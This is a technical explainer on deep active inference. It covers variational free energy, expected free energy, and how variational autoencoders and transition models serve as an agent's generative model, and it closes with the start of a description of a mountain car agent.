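# Deep active inference: neural networks as generative models of sensory input and its hidden causes

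## What must an active inference agent's generative model do?

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience of how agents, which may be animals, robots or computer programs, perceive and act. In this theory, an agent has an internal probabilistic model of how hidden causes in the world produce its sensory input. It uses the model to infer what is probably causing its current input and to choose actions that should lead to the input it prefers. Active inference is part of a wider proposal, the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced about twenty years ago. Under this principle, perception, learning and action are all ways of keeping one quantity, variational free energy, low.

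For much of its history, active inference was used to simulate behaviour in small tasks. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists reading, eye movements, habit learning, addictive choice and hallucinations among the theory's applications. Researchers usually wrote the generative model by hand. In deep active inference, neural networks learn the model from experience instead, and what the model must do determines what they have to learn.

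### Hidden causes and surprise

An observation, written o, is whatever reaches the agent's sensors, such as a temperature reading, a smell or a camera image. A latent state, written s, is the variable in the model that stands for the unobserved cause. In an example from Da Costa and colleagues, the warmth that a receptor registers is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. The latent state belongs to the model and only has to explain the input, so the world may not contain anything that matches it. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, point out that two agents in the same surroundings may organise their internal states quite differently.

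The generative model is a joint probability distribution over the two, p(o, s). In practice it is the product of two pieces:

p(o, s) = p(o|s) p(s)

The prior, p(s), is the probability of each state before the observation arrives. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of each observation if a given state holds. The model is "generative" because one can run it forwards, drawing a state from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood, and so produce artificial sensory input. Perception needs the opposite direction, from the observation back to the state, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

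p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the belief (meaning a probability distribution) the agent should hold after the observation. The denominator, p(o), is the total probability of the observation under the model, which statisticians call the evidence. Its negative logarithm, −ln p(o), is the surprise. An improbable observation has high surprise in this technical sense, even if nobody feels surprised. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

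For example, a box holds cheese with probability 0.5 and is otherwise empty. An agent beside it smells cheese with probability 0.9 if the box holds cheese and 0.2 if it is empty, since old smells linger. If the agent smells cheese, the evidence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so the surprise is −ln 0.55 ≈ 0.598 nats. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box holds cheese is then 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

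The agent can't compute the exact posterior without the denominator, p(o), and to get p(o) it has to add up p(o|s) p(s) over every state. The box has only two states, but a realistic model has one for every combination of values its unknown quantities can take. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a model with 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values. That is a small model by current standards, yet computing p(o) for it means adding up 10^80 terms, about the number of electrons in the universe. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes the exact sum over all possible past histories of the environment, and their number grows exponentially with the number of time steps. If the states are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which often has no closed-form solution.

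### Variational free energy

*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) recounts how Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators, working in machine learning, found a way to avoid the sum. They saw that one can turn approximate Bayesian inference into the optimisation of a quantity with the same mathematical form as the Helmholtz free energy of physics. The agent takes a manageable distribution q(s) as its belief and adjusts it to be as close to the posterior as possible, instead of calculating the posterior itself.

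The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise:

KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)]

As it stands this is no help, because it contains the very posterior that the agent cannot compute. But p(s|o) equals p(o, s) / p(o), and p(o) does not depend on s, so its logarithm comes out of the sum:

KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] + ln p(o)

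The sum that remains on the right is the variational free energy, F. Moving the last term across gives

F = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)]

The middle expression contains only the agent's chosen belief, q, and the model's joint distribution. The expression on the right gives the first reading of F, as surprise plus the error of the belief. Since the error cannot be negative, F is an upper bound on surprise. Changing q can lower F only by reducing the error, because surprise does not depend on q. Machine-learning researchers usually maximise −F, the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

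If one splits the joint distribution into likelihood and prior instead, the same quantity takes another shape:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o|s)

The first term is the complexity, or how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second is the accuracy, the log-probability of the observation averaged over the belief. On this reading, a good belief explains the observation while departing from the prior no more than necessary.

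Here are three beliefs that the agent by the box might hold once it has smelled cheese, in nats, each figure rounded separately.

| Belief that the box holds cheese | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no change from the prior) | 0 | −0.857 | 0.857 | 0.260 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 0.693 | −0.105 | 0.799 | 0.201 |
| 0.82 (the true posterior) | 0.219 | −0.379 | 0.598 | 0 |

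The agent that ignores the smell keeps its 50/50 belief, so it has zero complexity but poor accuracy. Its free energy exceeds the surprise by 0.260 nats, which is the divergence between that belief and the true posterior. The agent that jumps to certainty has the best accuracy in the table, but its added complexity cancels most of the benefit. F equals the surprise only when the agent's belief matches the true posterior.

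This reduces the computation only if q is restricted to a simple family, because F still contains an average over states. Da Costa and colleagues, for instance, give the belief a separate factor for each time step. In the 80-variable model, a belief that treats the variables as independent takes 800 probabilities to write down instead of 10^80. If the generative model also breaks into factors of a few variables each, the average splits into smaller averages that are easy to compute. However, the true posterior may lie outside the family, in which case some error always remains. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* notes that such approximations are also known to tend towards overconfidence.

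de Vries does not regard the leftover error as a mere defect of the method. A model that describes the world a little less well but permits quick, accurate inference can reach a lower free energy than a better model with intractable inference. For a robot that has to decide in milliseconds that seems the right way to keep score. It also means that a low F is no proof of a faithful model.

### Where action comes in

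The agent at the box can lower its free energy to 0.598 nats by revising its belief, but no further. To reduce the surprise itself, it needs a different observation, so it must act. This is the "active" part of the theory. In *On efficient computation in active inference*, Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023) describe this step as giving the agent a biased generative model, which assigns high probability to the observations the agent is meant to seek. If the model makes a body temperature near 37°C very probable, cold is surprising, and the agent can reduce that surprise by moving somewhere warm.

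In active inference, a goal is a probability distribution over observations, called the preference prior and written p̃(o). It differs from p(o), the probability of an observation under the agent's model of the world. For example, an agent may predict rain but prefer sunshine. The two distributions are easy to confuse, and many papers use the same letter for both. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) uses the tilde to distinguish them.

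What the agent chooses among are plans, sequences of future actions. The active inference literature calls a plan a policy, a word that reinforcement learning reserves for a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent cannot compute the variational free energy of a plan, because the observations in question have not happened yet. It can, however, use its model to predict them, and average over the predictions. The result is the expected free energy of the plan π. For one future step, with the average E taken over the states and observations that the model predicts under the plan,

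G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

where p̃(o, s) is the generative model with the preferences put in. The score for the whole plan is the sum over its steps, and lower is better. Researchers disagree about the standing of this quantity, and *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* does without it altogether, but most agents use it in one of two forms.

To reach the preference-plus-information form, write p̃(o, s) as p̃(o) times the posterior over states, and put in for that posterior the belief q(s|o, π) that the agent would hold after seeing o. Then

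G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[ln q(s|o, π) − ln q(s|π)]

The first term is small when the plan leads to observations with a high preferred probability. The second subtracts the information gain, which is how much the agent expects its uncertainty about the state to shrink. A plan can therefore score well because the agent expects it to lead to preferred observations or to reduce uncertainty about the state.

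The information gain also equals the uncertainty about the coming observation minus the part of that uncertainty which would persist even if the agent knew the state. Substituting this gives the risk-plus-ambiguity form:

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ p̃(o)] + E[H[p(o|s)]]

Risk is the divergence between predicted and preferred observations. Ambiguity is the average entropy H, or spread, of the likelihood, and it is high where the senses reveal little about the state. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in a dark room, which does not directly serve most goals but makes later observations less ambiguous.

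The box example illustrates both forms. Suppose the agent's preference prior gives the smell of cheese a probability of 0.8. The agent can sniff at the box, where the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.2, or at the far end of the room, where the probability of smelling cheese is 0.55 whatever the box contains. Both plans predict the smell with probability 0.55, so both have a risk of 0.159 nats. The ambiguity is 0.413 nats at the box and 0.688 across the room, so the totals are 0.572 and 0.847. In the other form, the preference term is 0.847 nats for both plans, and only sniffing at the box provides an information gain, of 0.275 nats. An agent that cared only about the smell would have no reason to prefer either plan, but this one favours the box because the smell there is evidence about what the box contains.

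How strongly the agent favours the box depends on the rule for turning scores into choices. The usual rule is the softmax function, which makes the probability of each plan proportional to e^(−G). This gives sniffing at the box a probability of about 57%. Many agents multiply G by an adjustable precision to strengthen or weaken the preference. In the common routine described by Rangarajan and Rao, the agent then adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action, samples a first action from the totals, carries it out, observes the result and plans again.

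One variant of G, which de Vries uses, places the preferences on states, so that risk compares predicted states with preferred ones. Da Costa and colleagues show that this nearly agrees with the version above as long as the agent's predicted posterior is close to the true one. Mazzaglia and colleagues use a formulation in which the agent is unsure of the model's parameters as well as the state. G then gains a second information term, for how much the plan would teach the agent about the parameters.

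### Agents built from tables

Up to this point the model could have been anything. In the classic agents it is a set of tables over finite lists of states, observations and actions, a structure that control theorists call a partially observable Markov decision process. By convention each table has a letter:

- A holds the likelihood, with one column per state and one row per possible observation.
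- B holds the transitions, a square table for each action with the probability of every next state given every current one.
- C holds the preferences over observations.
- D holds the probabilities of the starting state.
- E, which many agents leave uniform, holds the prior probability of each plan and can encode habits.

With these, the agent can update its belief in a few steps of arithmetic. It applies the B table for the action it has just performed to its last belief, multiplies the result by the entries of A for the new observation, and rescales so that the numbers sum to one. In a small enough world, this gives the exact posterior. To plan, the agent applies B repeatedly to predict states, uses A to turn these into predicted observations, and scores the observations with C.

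Agents with hand-written tables can learn the numbers in them, mostly by counting, but the researcher still decides what the states, observations and actions are. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), for example, focuses on an agent that learns A from counts of which outcomes went with which states. The approach is attractive because every entry has a meaning one can read off, and researchers continue to use it. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022) published *pymdp*, a software library for building these agents, and *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) uses the tables to model how people make visual decisions.

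Probability tables become impractically large as the number of states and possible observations grows. Rangarajan and Rao test their agent on a nine-by-nine grid with four actions, and for its 81 states the B table has 81 × 81 × 4 = 26,244 entries. Observations can require far larger tables. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels can take 2^100 forms, roughly 10^30, and a likelihood table would need a row for each. Each pixel can have its own small table instead, but someone still has to list the states of the world that would explain the pixels.

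The number of plans grows fastest. It equals the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps, as Champion, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) state in *Branching Time Active Inference*. Four actions over ten steps give 4^10 = 1,048,576 plans, and an eleventh step makes it more than four million. The standard agent also stores a belief over all states for every plan at every step, which on the nine-by-nine grid would come to about 850 million numbers. In the case that Paul and colleagues work out, with eight actions and fifteen steps, there are 35 trillion plans. A computer scoring a million plans per second would take over a year to make one decision.

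Pruning helps somewhat, because the agent can drop a plan as soon as its expected free energy rises far above that of the best plan so far. Da Costa and colleagues think that people do something similar, but they concede that pruning fails for long horizons. Neural networks don't by themselves reduce the number of plans, but they can remove the need for large tables of states and observations, because a network computes a probability from its input instead of looking it up.

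Mazzaglia and colleagues derive the minimum set of networks from the free energy of a single step. Its complexity term compares a belief formed with the new observation to a prediction made without it, and its accuracy term asks how probable that observation is under the belief. That calls for three distributions, and acting on them calls for two further parts. A deep agent must therefore find replacements for the following:

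- The likelihood table. A decoder takes a latent state and outputs a distribution over observations, such as the pixels of an image.
- The explicit use of Bayes' rule. An encoder takes an observation and outputs a belief about the latent state in one pass. This is amortised inference: the cost of optimising beliefs falls on training, and the agent does not pay it afresh for every observation. An encoder and a decoder together make up a variational autoencoder, the usual starting point for these agents.
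- The transition table. A transition model takes the current latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state.
- The preference table. The designer can no longer fill in a number for every possible observation, and has to define the preference prior over images or latent states in some other way.
- The complete list of plans. A search procedure that examines only some of them can take its place, or a policy network that proposes actions directly.

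## How is a variational autoencoder trained to be that model?

The encoder and decoder start with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, so their first beliefs and predictions are worthless. Training improves both together by lowering a single loss over many observations. Two groups found the method independently and almost simultaneously (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the name variational autoencoder, or VAE. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) described much the same model and called its loss the free energy.

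The model also needs a prior over latent states. In the basic VAE, this prior is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 for every component of the latent state, and it has no parameters to learn. An agent's model instead uses a prediction from the previous state as the prior, but the training step is the same.

### One training step

For a single observation o, the step runs like this:

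1. The encoder takes in o and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component of the latent state. These define the belief q(s|o), a normal (Gaussian) distribution. It is "diagonal", meaning that its components are independent of one another.
2. The program draws a random number ε from the standard normal distribution for each component and computes a sample of the latent state, s = μ + σε.
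3. The decoder takes in s and outputs a distribution over observations. For black-and-white pixels, this is the probability that each pixel is white. For real-valued data it is usually a Gaussian around a predicted value f(s).
4. The program computes the loss, L = KL[q(s|o) ‖ p(s)] − ln p(o|s).
5. Backpropagation, which works through the chain rule of calculus from the loss back to the input, finds how L changes with every weight in both networks. An optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers L.

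Kingma and Welling process observations in batches of 100 and draw one latent state per observation, which they found to be enough at that batch size.

The loss L has the same two terms as variational free energy F. The divergence is the complexity and the log-probability is the accuracy, except that L takes the log-probability at one sampled state, whereas F averages it over the whole belief. Averaged over the noise ε, L is exactly F. Machine-learning papers tend to call the divergence the regularisation term and the negative log-probability the reconstruction error. If the decoder is a Gaussian with a fixed variance v, −ln p(o|s) is the squared error (o − f(s))² divided by 2v, plus a constant.

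The divergence needs no sampling, because for a Gaussian belief and a standard normal prior it has a closed form:

KL[N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1)] = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

For a diagonal Gaussian, the total KL divergence is the sum of this expression over the components. A belief N(1, 0.5²) has a KL divergence of ½ (1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) = 0.818 nats from the prior, of which 0.5 comes from the shifted mean and the rest from the belief being narrower than the prior. If the prior is N(m, r²) instead, the formula becomes ln(r/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / 2r² − ½.

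Suppose the observation is the number 2 and the encoder outputs the belief above, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. The decoder has one weight, w = 1, and predicts ws with variance 1. If the sampled noise is 0.6, the sampled state is 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, and the prediction is also 1.3. The prediction error is 0.7, so −ln p(o|s) = 0.919 + 0.245 = 1.164 nats. Adding the KL divergence of 0.818 nats gives a loss of 1.982 nats.

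This model is simple enough to calculate the surprise exactly, and it is 2.266 nats. The loss from this one draw is lower because free energy is an upper bound on surprise only when averaged over the noise. That average is 2.362 nats, about 0.1 above the surprise. The excess arises because the belief is too narrow, since the true posterior has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.707. The gradients from this draw would correctly raise σ. They would also lower μ slightly, which is an error due to the noise, since μ is already right. Such errors average out over many steps.

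Adjusting the encoder's weights can lower free energy only by reducing the error of the belief. Adjusting the decoder's weights can lower the surprise itself, because they are part of the generative model. In active inference terms, running the trained encoder is perception, and adjusting the decoder is learning about the world.

### The reparameterisation trick

If step 2 drew s directly from N(μ, σ²), the samples would have the same distribution, but backpropagation would stop there. Backpropagation requires the derivative of s with respect to μ, and a random draw has no such derivative because it is not a function of μ. The encoder would receive gradients only from the divergence term and would learn to output the prior for every observation.

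Writing the sample as s = μ + σε moves the randomness into ε, which depends on no weight. For any smooth function g of the latent state, such as the reconstruction error, the average over the belief becomes an average over the noise:

E[g(s)] with s from N(μ, σ²) = E[g(μ + σε)] with ε from N(0, 1)

The distribution on the right does not depend on μ or σ, so the derivative can go inside the average (*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, 2019). The derivative is E[g′(μ + σε)] with respect to μ and E[g′(μ + σε) ε] with respect to σ. A single draw of ε gives an unbiased estimate of both.

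The score-function estimator, also called the likelihood-ratio method, works without the trick. It multiplies g(s) by the derivative of ln q(s) instead of differentiating g. Kingma and Welling rejected it because its variance is too high to be practical. In the example above, both methods give an average gradient of −1 for μ from the squared-error term. But the variance of a single estimate is 0.25 with the trick and 5.4 without it, so about 22 draws must be averaged to match one reparameterised draw.

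Rezende and colleagues also derive the gradients from older identities for Gaussians. That method requires second derivatives, and the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of latent dimensions, so they too adopt the change of variables.

The trick works for Gaussians and many other continuous distributions, but not for categorical states such as "full" or "empty", because no smooth function turns noise into a choice between them. Mazzaglia and colleagues list substitutes for categorical states, including the likelihood-ratio method, and note that active inference researchers have mostly used diagonal Gaussians.

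### One encoder for every observation

The older way to fit a belief is to optimise its mean and variance separately for each observation. Classical active inference does this when states are continuous, typically through predictive coding, a theory of the brain as a hierarchy that keeps correcting its predictions. In *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (2022), Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues write the update as a balance of two errors. The mean shifts to reduce the mismatch between observation and prediction, but its distance from its prior value pulls it back.

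In the one-number example, with a step size of 0.1, μ starts at the prior mean of 0 and moves to 0.2 after the first update and 0.36 after the second. After twenty updates it is at 0.99, close to the true posterior mean of 1, whereas a trained encoder outputs its answer in one pass.

Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, distinguishes iterative from amortised inference by what the optimiser adjusts. In iterative inference it adjusts the mean and variance directly, while in amortised inference it adjusts the weights of a function that outputs them, with the same weights used for the whole dataset. Iterative inference retains nothing from earlier observations, so an image the agent has met a thousand times takes as much computation to interpret as a new one. What an encoder learns from one observation carries over to the next,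 and Rezende and colleagues credit this sharing with speeding up both training and inference.

An encoder that receives only the current observation can't adjust to a new context, because its answers reflect the conditions it was trained in. Suppose it is trained on boxes of which half hold cheese, and learns to output a probability of 0.82 that a box holds cheese when the agent smells cheese. If the agent then moves to a house where only one box in ten holds cheese, Bayes' rule gives 0.09 / 0.27, or one third, but the encoder still outputs 0.82. Designers can give the encoder the previous state along with the observation, and in agents they normally do, so Tschantz and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that amortised inference cannot take context into account. But the encoder can use only the kinds of context that appeared in its training data.

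Accuracy suffers too. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much. They call the excess of free energy over surprise the inference gap and split it in two. The approximation gap is what remains even with the best possible belief in the chosen family. The amortisation gap is the further loss from using the encoder's belief instead of that best one. To separate them, the researchers optimised a belief individually for each of up to 1,000 training images per dataset. These are their results for diagonal Gaussian beliefs, in nats per image:

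| Dataset | Estimated surprise | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 89.80 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.47 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 816.9 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

On the photographs, the shared encoder accounts for over 70% of the gap. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap on Fashion-MNIST only somewhat, from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) adds a third component to account for the optimiser not having found the best weights yet, and shows that a persistent amortisation gap also leaves a residual error in the convergence of training.

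*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an over-flexible encoder fits the training set too closely, which harms both its own generalisation and the decoder's. Rezende and colleagues had already found it essential to add noise to the encoder during training, because without it the beliefs were inaccurate for unseen data. Generalisation matters more for an agent that explores than for a model of a fixed set of images, because the agent will keep encountering unseen data.

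One compromise is to start from the encoder's belief and refine it with a few steps of iterative inference. Tschantz and colleagues built such a network for MNIST digits and trained its encoder to predict the final beliefs from the iterative phase. The hybrid classified digits as well as pure predictive coding did. It needed fewer refinement steps as images became familiar, and more again when the data changed. The encoder alone reached the hybrid's accuracy only slowly, so refinement is most useful early on, when data are scarce.

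*Iterative Amortized Hierarchical VAE* (Penninga and van Sloun, 2026) reports more recent figures for a deep VAE with 30 to 40 layers of latent variables. On MRI scans, the encoder alone reached a squared error of 161.2 in 0.08 seconds. Adding fifty refinement steps reduced the error to 145.0 in 0.29 seconds. On CIFAR-10 photographs, fifty steps took nearly five times as long as the encoder alone and reduced the error by only 2%. The method refines a sampled latent state rather than a whole belief, so these results provide little evidence about whether refinement would improve an agent's estimates of its own uncertainty.

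If refinement is also part of training, each additional step needs more memory and computation. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) avoids this by using a second network to adjust the encoder to each input, so inference takes only a single pass.

### When the true posterior is not a Gaussian

An agent that cannot tell which of two identical corridors it is in needs a belief with two peaks, but a Gaussian has only one. *The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) illustrates this with a toy world in which the observation is the square of the latent state plus noise. An observation of 4 then fits s = 2 and s = −2 equally well, which a Gaussian belief cannot express.

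A Gaussian encoder can also make the decoder worse. In the example, the decoder could represent the square exactly, but it became mostly linear when trained together with a Gaussian encoder, because a linear decoder has Gaussian posteriors. A decoder can lower the free energy by describing the data better or by making the posterior easier for the encoder to match, and here the two conflict.

The best-known remedy is a normalising flow. It starts with a Gaussian sample and passes it through a series of invertible functions that bend the distribution into a more complex shape. If one function T turns s into s′, the new density is

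q′(s′) = q(s) / |det ∂T/∂s|

where the determinant measures how much T stretches the space around s. Stretching thins out the density. The functions must be ones whose determinant is cheap to compute. Cremer and colleagues use functions that split the latent state into halves, and rescale and shift each half by amounts that small networks compute from the other. The reparameterisation trick still works, since the sample remains a smooth function of the noise.

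Their flow-based beliefs reduced the approximation gap on the simplified CIFAR-10 from 14.75 to 1.60 nats, but the amortisation gap rose from 37.47 to 42.12 nats, and the model's estimated surprise was 3.7 nats higher than with plain Gaussians. Flows probably helped so little partly because the decoder adapts to its encoder. On MNIST, the gap between the surprise and the best estimate from Gaussian beliefs was 24.6 nats for a model trained with flows, but only 1.43 nats for one trained with Gaussians, because its decoder had learned to produce simple posteriors.

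Premkumar and Lucioni use a diffusion model as the encoder, which produces a sample through many small denoising steps. They present it as a proof of concept and concede that the Gaussian encoder, after a decade of refinement, is hard to outperform.

### Collapse, blur and the weight on the divergence

The loss has a trivial solution, called posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the prior for every observation, the decoder ignores the latent state and predicts the average observation, and the complexity is zero. An active inference agent cannot use such a model to choose between plans. Its belief after an observation always equals its belief before it, so every plan has zero information gain. The imagined states that a plan leads to also carry no information about what the agent will observe.

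*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance, training ends in posterior collapse when that variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. The one-number model illustrates why, since it predicts observations with a total variance of w² + v, where v is the decoder's variance. If the data's variance is less than v, any nonzero w makes the fit worse, and with w = 0 the latent state has no effect. In tests on synthetic data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, the divergence fell to zero as the decoder variance passed 1.

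Collapse can also occur when the decoder is powerful enough to model the data without the latent state, as Premkumar and Lucioni point out. Such a decoder, for example one that predicts each pixel or word from the ones before it, gains little from using the latent state.

Most remedies change the weight on the divergence term, usually written β. Some start β near zero and raise it during training, which is called annealing, while others keep it low throughout. *λ-VAE* (2026) lists other approaches, such as richer belief families, and argues that all of them patch the objective without a unified account of the cause. Annealing is not guaranteed to work. *E-MoE* (2026) reports on a language model whose latent variable settled at about 0.14 nats per token, close to collapse, despite annealing.

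For a Gaussian decoder with variance v, minimising β times the divergence plus the squared error over 2v is the same as minimising the divergence plus the squared error over 2βv. Setting β below one is therefore equivalent to assuming that the decoder's predictions are more precise, which is why it works against collapse.

Current image generators take this to an extreme. They use a VAE to compress images and a separate diffusion model to learn the distribution of the compressed codes. According to *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), most such systems set β to around one millionth, which makes the encoder practically deterministic. *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) uses the same weight and calls the term β multiplies "not a generative prior but a light regularizer". *SpeeDiff* (2026) varied the weight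 and got the best images at one hundred-thousandth, where the typical σ was about 0.03. Generation got worse when the weight was zero or much higher.

These numbers do not carry over between systems because they depend on how each program scales its reconstruction error. For the music model in *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), a weight of 0.01 was strong regularisation, with a typical σ of 0.76. The program counted the reconstruction error per token and the divergence once per sequence.

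An image generator doesn't need meaningful values of σ, because another model handles the probabilities. But an active inference agent gets its uncertainty about the world from σ, so using an image generator's β would make the agent nearly certain about everything it sees.

The other common complaint about VAEs is that their images are blurry. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the blur from the squared error. If several different images lead to the same latent state, the prediction with the lowest expected error is their average. When half of them show a ball on the left and half on the right, the decoder draws two faint balls. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) explains that natural images add to the problem because most of their power is in coarse features, which therefore dominate the loss.

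*Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) distinguishes two faults that go by this name. A model can fail to reproduce the images it is given, often because the decoder variance is badly chosen. Or it can reproduce them clearly but still generate poor images from states drawn from the prior. The second fault is more worrying for planning, because an agent predicts the future from states that no observation has corrected.

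*Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* sharpens images by adding a loss that compares images with their reconstructions using another network's features, and a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from reconstructions. With these additions, the total loss is no longer a bound on surprise. A decoder that predicts each pixel from the previous ones keeps the bound and gives sharper samples, but it is more likely to ignore the latent variables, a failure called collapse.

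### What the agent can be uncertain about

In a standard VAE, the distribution over the latent state has a mean and variance that depend on the observation, but designers often fix the variance of the predicted observation in advance. The entropy of the likelihood is then the same for every state, so the ambiguity term of the expected free energy cannot favour one plan over another. An agent with such a decoder can represent dark places or unreliable sensors only through the spread of its beliefs about the state.

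Training finds a single value for each network weight. This point estimate is roughly the most probable set of weights. Kingma and Welling put a Gaussian prior on the weights, as do Rezende and colleagues for the decoder, but in training the prior reduces to a small penalty on large weights. Kingma and Welling also derive a version with a full distribution over the decoder's weights in an appendix, but leave the experiments to future work.

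An agent that learns its likelihood table by counting can distinguish 5 cases in 10 from 500 in 1,000. Both suggest a probability of one half, but the first estimate should change much more with new evidence. A VAE's trained weights don't record how much data they were learned from, so a VAE agent can be unsure which state it is in while treating its model of how the world works as certain, even in a room it has never entered.

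A point estimate of the model's parameters removes their information term from the expected free energy, because it has no spread for new data to reduce. Restoring the term requires some distribution over the weights. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe two approximations that active inference researchers have tried. With dropout, the program switches off random parts of the network and treats the variation in its outputs as uncertainty. With an ensemble, several networks learn from the same data, and their disagreement shows where there was too little data to determine the answer. Several of the implementations they surveyed used neither method, only a single set of weights.

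## How does the model learn what follows an action?

An agent's model replaces the fixed prior of a basic variational autoencoder with the output of the transition model. That prior can't help predict the result of an action, because it is the same whatever the agent has just done.

### The free energy of a sequence

If o, s and a now stand for whole sequences, the generative model is a product with one transition and one likelihood per time step:

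p(o, s|a) = Πₜ p(sₜ|sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) p(oₜ|sₜ)

The encoder changes too. It takes in the previous latent state and action along with the new observation, so its belief is q(sₜ|sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The free energy then becomes a sum over time steps:

F = Σₜ E[KL[q(sₜ|sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ|sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − ln p(oₜ|sₜ)]

This is an upper bound on the surprise of the whole sequence, given the actions. During training, the program draws one latent state per step with the reparameterisation trick and passes it to the next step. The first step has no predecessor, so programs usually start from a vector of zeros.

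The divergence measures how much two beliefs about the same moment differ. The encoder computes the filtered state using the current observation, and the transition model computes the imagined state without it.

The decoder appears only in the accuracy term of this sum and learns, as before, to predict observations from latent states. The transition model appears only in the divergence term and learns to predict the encoder's next belief without receiving the new observation. The encoder appears in both terms, so its beliefs have to explain the observation while staying close to the transition model's prediction.

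Suppose the latent state is the position, in metres, of a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. The command "forward" moves it 1.4 metres half of the time and 0.6 metres otherwise, and the encoder locates it with a standard deviation of 0.2. If an untrained transition model predicts no movement, N(0, 0.5²), the encoder's estimate diverges from this prediction by 4.416 nats after a long move and 1.216 after a short one, or 2.816 on average. The best Gaussian prediction lowers the average to 0.805 nats. It has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.447, wide enough to cover both outcomes and the encoder's uncertainty. The transition model thus learns both the average result of an action and how much that result varies.

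A Gaussian prediction can do better than 0.805 nats only if the previous latent state contains some sign that a slip is coming. A model learns to represent things that no sensor measures because they improve its predictions in this way. For example, a single position reading does not reveal velocity, but a latent state that includes velocity makes the next position easier to predict. The gradient of the divergence passes back through the sampled latent state to the encoder at the previous step and trains the encoder to include velocity.

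Posterior collapse remains a risk, because the divergence also shrinks if the encoder copies the prediction. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to split the divergence into two losses. One trains the transition model to match the encoder, and the other keeps the encoder close to the transition model. Designers can then put more weight on the first. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) does this with a weighting factor of 0.8, for a robot arm that moves balls between a dish, a pot and a pan.

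### The first deep active inference agent

*Deep Active Inference* (Ueltzhöffer, 2018) introduced the first agent of this kind and tested it on the mountain car problem, a standard reinforcement learning exercise. A car starts at rest at the bottom of a valley, at position −0.5. It has 30 time steps and should spend the last ten at position 1.0, up the slope to the right. At position 0, the slope pulls the car back with a force of 0.05, but the motor can produce only 0.03. The car therefore has to drive left first, away from the goal, to gain momentum.

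At each step the agent receives a position reading with a noise of 0.01, a second signal that is a bell-shaped function of position and peaks at the goal, and its own motor setting. It gets no velocity reading. Its latent state has ten units. The transition model computes the mean and standard deviation of the next latent state with one layer each. The encoder has two hidden layers of ten units, and the decoder has three. A policy network with one hidden layer turns the latent state into a motor setting.

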